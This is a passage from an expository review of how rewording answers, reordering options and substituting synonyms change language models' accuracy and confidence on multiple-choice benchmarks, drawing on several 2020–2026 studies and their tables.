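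The same paper points out that competition cannot change the model's choice if the unlisted strings have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. Confidence can still change a great deal. Suppose the top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.20, and the unlisted strings have the remaining 0.25. The gap is 0.35, so the choice cannot change. The normalized confidence is 0.55/0.75, or 0.73. The true figure is 0.80 if the unlisted strings are all synonyms of the leading option, and 0.55 if they are all synonyms of the other.

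In 2020, Jiang and colleagues tried to improve calibration by adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each candidate answer. They made the paraphrases by translating the answer into German and back, kept five, and normalized the totals over the candidates. With a 3-billion-parameter question-answering model, this lowered ECE from 0.057 to 0.051 on one group of multiple-choice datasets and from 0.144 to 0.122 on a harder one. It made no difference when the model had to extract answers from a passage. With an 11-billion-parameter version, ECE on the easier group did not improve, going from 0.034 to 0.035. One likely reason for the small gains is that the prompts listed the options, which encourages a model to use the listed wording.

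Jiang and colleagues' driving-test example doesn't quite show probability being divided. They report 0.04 for "devoted", 0.94 for "dedicated", 0.11 for "commitment" and 0.39 for "dedication". These add up to 1.48, so they can't be shares of a single total. They may have normalized each paraphrase separately against the other options.

### Rewording every option

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) revisits the problem with a method called ParaEval. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 writes five alternative wordings for every answer option, right or wrong. The model under test then assigns each wording a log-probability given the question, and each option is scored by its highest log-probability.

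The next table shows how a 1-billion-parameter English model answered two questions from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The normalized scores are calculated from log-probabilities published by Janeiro and colleagues.

| Option in the benchmark | Best wording found | Score, original wording | Score, best wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| parasite-host (correct) | parasitism | 0.24 | 0.93 |
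| mutualism | unchanged | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| commensalism | unchanged | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| predator-prey | unchanged | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| They slow down (correct) | Their speed decreases | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| They speed up | Their speed increases | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| They decrease in size | They get smaller | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| They decrease in number | unchanged | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The benchmark's wording hid the model's knowledge on the question about ecological relationships but exaggerated it on the question about speed. The model's confidence in the right answer to the speed question was fairly high, mostly because the wrong answer was worded unfavorably. Once both answers had the same form, the model's confidence in each was nearly equal.

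Janeiro and colleagues chose these examples because the model's answer changed, so the shifts are larger than usual. Across all of ARC-Easy, the best wording raised the log-probability by an average of 1.50 for correct options and 1.79 for wrong ones, which multiplies their probabilities by about 4.5 and 6. Most of this cancels out when scores are normalized. With two options, the remaining difference of 0.29 would lower a confidence of 0.70 in the correct one to 0.64.

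Rewording turned 102 wrong answers into right ones and 149 right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points, but about one question in ten changed between right and wrong.

Part of the effect comes from which phrases appeared in a model's training data. Janeiro and colleagues trained one model on English text and another on the same text after machine translation into Spanish and back. With the original wording of the ARC-Easy benchmark, the first model scored 72.3% and the second 70.0%. With the best wording for each option, they scored 70.4% and 70.3%.

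Taking the highest score is reasonable for testing whether a model knows a fact in some form, but not for estimating confidence. In the Moon example, the highest score gives the United States 0.50, while adding the probabilities gives 0.65. The choice made little difference to accuracy on ARC-Easy, where the 1-billion-parameter model scored 70.5% with the maximum and 71.2% with the sum. One wording usually has most of the probability, so the sum is close to the maximum.

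A single faulty paraphrase can also determine the result on a question when only the best paraphrase counts. For example, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" became "Streak test", which gives the technical name for something the original only described. Two of the researchers checked 20 English paraphrases and approved 19, but the sample is so small that the true error rate could be as high as about 25%. Claude also answered each question, and the researchers added its answer as a variant only if it was correct. That may give the right option a more natural wording than the wrong options.

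### Why all the options need new wordings

Adding rewordings of only the correct option raises measured accuracy even if the model scores every wording at random. Suppose the correct option has six wordings and each of three wrong options has one. Each of the nine wordings is equally likely to get the highest score, so the model appears to choose correctly 6/9 of the time, or 67%, instead of the 25% expected with one wording per option. If every option has six wordings, the rate is 6/24, or 25%.

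A weak model's results resemble this calculation. On MMLU, the 1-billion-parameter English model scored 33.3% with the original wording, 62.5% when only the correct option had paraphrases, and 34.0% when every option had paraphrases. Almost all of the apparent gain came from giving the correct option more attempts. The same effect would inflate confidence scores, because extra wordings can raise an option's maximum or summed score but never lower it.

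Janeiro and colleagues repeated the comparison on four open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. The table gives their accuracy in English.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, original | All options reworded | Only the correct option | MMLU, original | All options reworded | Only the correct option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.2% | 66.5% | 72.4% | 53.1% | 54.1% | 66.0% |
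| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.8% | 66.2% | 71.8% | 54.6% | 55.4% | 66.1% |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 66.5% | 67.1% | 73.5% | 58.4% | 59.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 57.4% | 57.9% | 66.4% | 48.6% | 50.0% | 61.4% |

Sensitivity to answer wording therefore persists in models of this size. Across all the English benchmarks, rewording only the correct option raised accuracy by 3.4 to 12.9 points. Rewording all the options changed it by −3.3 to 1.4 points. These figures show that rewording can change which option scores highest, but they don't measure how much confidence changes. The published log-probability averages cover only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

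### Reordering the options

Many tests keep different wordings of an answer from competing for probability by labeling the options with letters and measuring the probability of each letter. Every answer is then a single token, but the score depends on each option's position as well as its content.

Suppose a model prefers the letter A. On a question with two options, the content favors the correct option by odds of 2 to 1, and the letter preference favors A by 3 to 1. If the correct option is A, the odds multiply to 6 to 1, which gives a confidence of 0.86 in the correct answer. If it is B, the odds are 2 to 3 and that confidence is 0.40. Reordering the options changes the model's answer even though its judgment of the content is the same. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.63, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.67, the confidence implied by the content alone.

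*Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) measured the probability that two small Qwen3 models gave each answer letter on 1,200 four-option questions, each with its options in eight different orders. It also tested compressed versions, which store the model's weights less precisely to save memory. In one example, the researchers asked the 0.6-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight which items would be most useful during a power failure. It chose A in each of the first four orders, whichever option was there. When the researchers averaged each option's probability over those four orders, "flashlights and extra batteries" came first with 0.38, and the next option had 0.24.

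Averaging over four option orders cut this compressed model's ECE from 0.33 to 0.09 and raised its accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8%. If the original error was all overconfidence, the model's average confidence with a single order was about 0.68. Higher accuracy would then account for roughly half of the improvement in ECE, and lower confidence for the rest. The compressed model is an extreme case, since at full precision averaging raised the same model's accuracy by 5.3 points and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's by 3.8.

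In the full-precision results, the worst case also differed considerably from the average. In the larger model, two orders of the same question led to different answers 28% of the time, but 55% of questions had at least one changed answer among the eight orders. For the smaller model, the figures were 42% and 77%. The first figure is relevant to a user who sees one order, and the second to someone who can try all eight.

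A confidence score can help identify unstable answers. *Maya a1* (2026) tests Laya, a specialized decision model, on reordered options. Answers changed in 54% of cases in the third of questions with the lowest average confidence, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the highest third. This is partly because a small change in score can displace a top option at 0.51 but not one at 0.95. Averaging over orders raised Laya's accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7%, because most of its errors were the same in every order.

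Low confidence doesn't predict changed answers in every model. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) examines another kind of decision model and measures how certain it is about each option on its own. Reordering changed answers most often on questions where this measure showed uncertainty. Yet when the model saw the full list of 20 options, the average probability of its top choice was between 93% and 99.5%, even on the uncertain questions. If the top choice had a typical probability of 93% in both orders, a changed answer means that the original choice fell from 93% to 7% or less.

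Option order can also affect the confidence a model states in words. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to state better calibrated numbers, using targets taken either from a probe or from the share of the model's sampled answers that were correct. On multiple-choice questions, stated confidence depended half as much on option order with the probe targets as with the sampling targets. Both kinds of target were meant to represent the chance of a correct answer, so the source of the training numbers affects stability as well as calibration.

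### Three wordings in eight orders

*RoParQ* labels a model's confidence on a question inconsistent if the model is right in all eight option orders under only one or two of the three wordings. A question gets this label even if the model is right 23 times out of 24, so the rates below measure how often inconsistency occurs, not how large it is.

The benchmark's author, Minjoon Choi, computed these rates only for Llama 3.1 8B, which he used to select the questions.

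| Source | Questions tested | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 2,174 | 16% |
| MMLU | 3,899 | 18% |
| CommonsenseQA | 6,995 | 30% |
| MathQA | 18,542 | 39% |

The rate was 24% for the three general-knowledge sources combined, although average accuracy was between 77.0% and 79.2% for all three wordings. In mathematics, accuracy was 59.7% on the original questions and 53.8% on the paraphrases written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Some of those paraphrases may have changed the problem or made it harder to follow.

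Choi then tested ten models on the inconsistent questions. For each wording of a question, he computed a model's accuracy over the eight orders. He then took the standard deviation across the three wordings and averaged it over questions. The paper reports the negative base-2 logarithm of this average. The next table shows the average itself, so lower values mean that accuracy was steadier across wordings.

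| Model | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.264 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.107 | 0.116 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.104 | 0.074 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.158 | 0.151 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.115 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.139 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.114 | 0.061 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.096 | 0.047 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.099 | 0.055 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.093 | 0.028 |

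Choi concludes that consistency generally improves with model size. The sharp improvement from the smallest Llama model to the next is unreliable evidence for this, because the benchmark contains only questions that the smallest one answered inconsistently. The results for the Mistral models, and for the Qwen3 models on general knowledge, support the conclusion without this problem. In mathematics, however, the smaller Qwen3 model was more consistent. DeepSeek-R1, the only model in the table designed mainly for long reasoning, was no more consistent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

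To reduce the inconsistency, Choi fine-tuned the three smallest models to restate each question, write a paraphrase and check that the same option was still right before answering.

| Model | General knowledge, before → after | Mathematics, before → after | Mathematics accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 → 0.162 | 0.264 → 0.201 | 73.8% → 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.158 → 0.138 | 0.151 → 0.163 | 34.4% → 40.5% |
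| Qwen3 4B | 0.139 → 0.132 | 0.045 → 0.035 | 94.2% → 95.1% |

The spread fell in five of the six comparisons, but Llama became less accurate in mathematics, and Mistral became less consistent. Only the fine-tuned models received a prompt to paraphrase the question first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompt. A prompt to restate the question did not reliably help in the forecasting tests by Fluri and colleagues, which makes training the more plausible cause. However, those tests used different models and tasks.

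### Stock phrases before an answer

*The Confidence Manifold* calls its reworded answers "paraphrases", but they differ only in stock openings such as "Simply put". The probe also reads the model's activations at the last token, and that token is normally the same with or without an opening.

The paper compares the Qwen2-7B probe's AUROC of 0.926 on the altered answers with 0.998 on the training data and reports a loss of 7.2%. That comparison mixes the effect of the openings with the effect of moving to unseen questions. A better baseline is the 0.94 that the same model's probe achieved on unseen questions with unaltered answers. Against that baseline, the openings lower AUROC by only about 0.01, which is within the margin of error.

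This is good evidence that a probe can be unaffected by a stock opening, but it is little evidence about synonyms, because changing "parasite-host" to "parasitism" replaces the tokens that the probe reads. The tests of reworded factual statements by Mahaut and colleagues are more relevant to such changes, and in those tests the probe scores varied widely for many facts.

### Synonyms in the question

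There is little direct evidence on how much confidence changes when someone replaces a few words of a question with ordinary or randomly chosen synonyms. Yang and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, but they did not measure how much an existing confidence score changed. Most other studies let a language model rewrite the whole question, which makes it hard to separate the effect of new words from the effect of new sentence structure.

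*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tested deliberately harmful prompt changes rather than ordinary rewording, and found that they could reduce average stated confidence by up to 30%.

The worst-case shift can be much larger than the typical one, even if each synonym has a modest effect. Suppose that random substitutions change a score by normally distributed amounts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The average size of a shift is 0.04, but the lowest score among 20 such versions will on average be about 0.09 below the original. An experiment on ordinary synonyms would have to choose substitutions at random, check that they preserve the meaning without looking at the scores, and report every shift.
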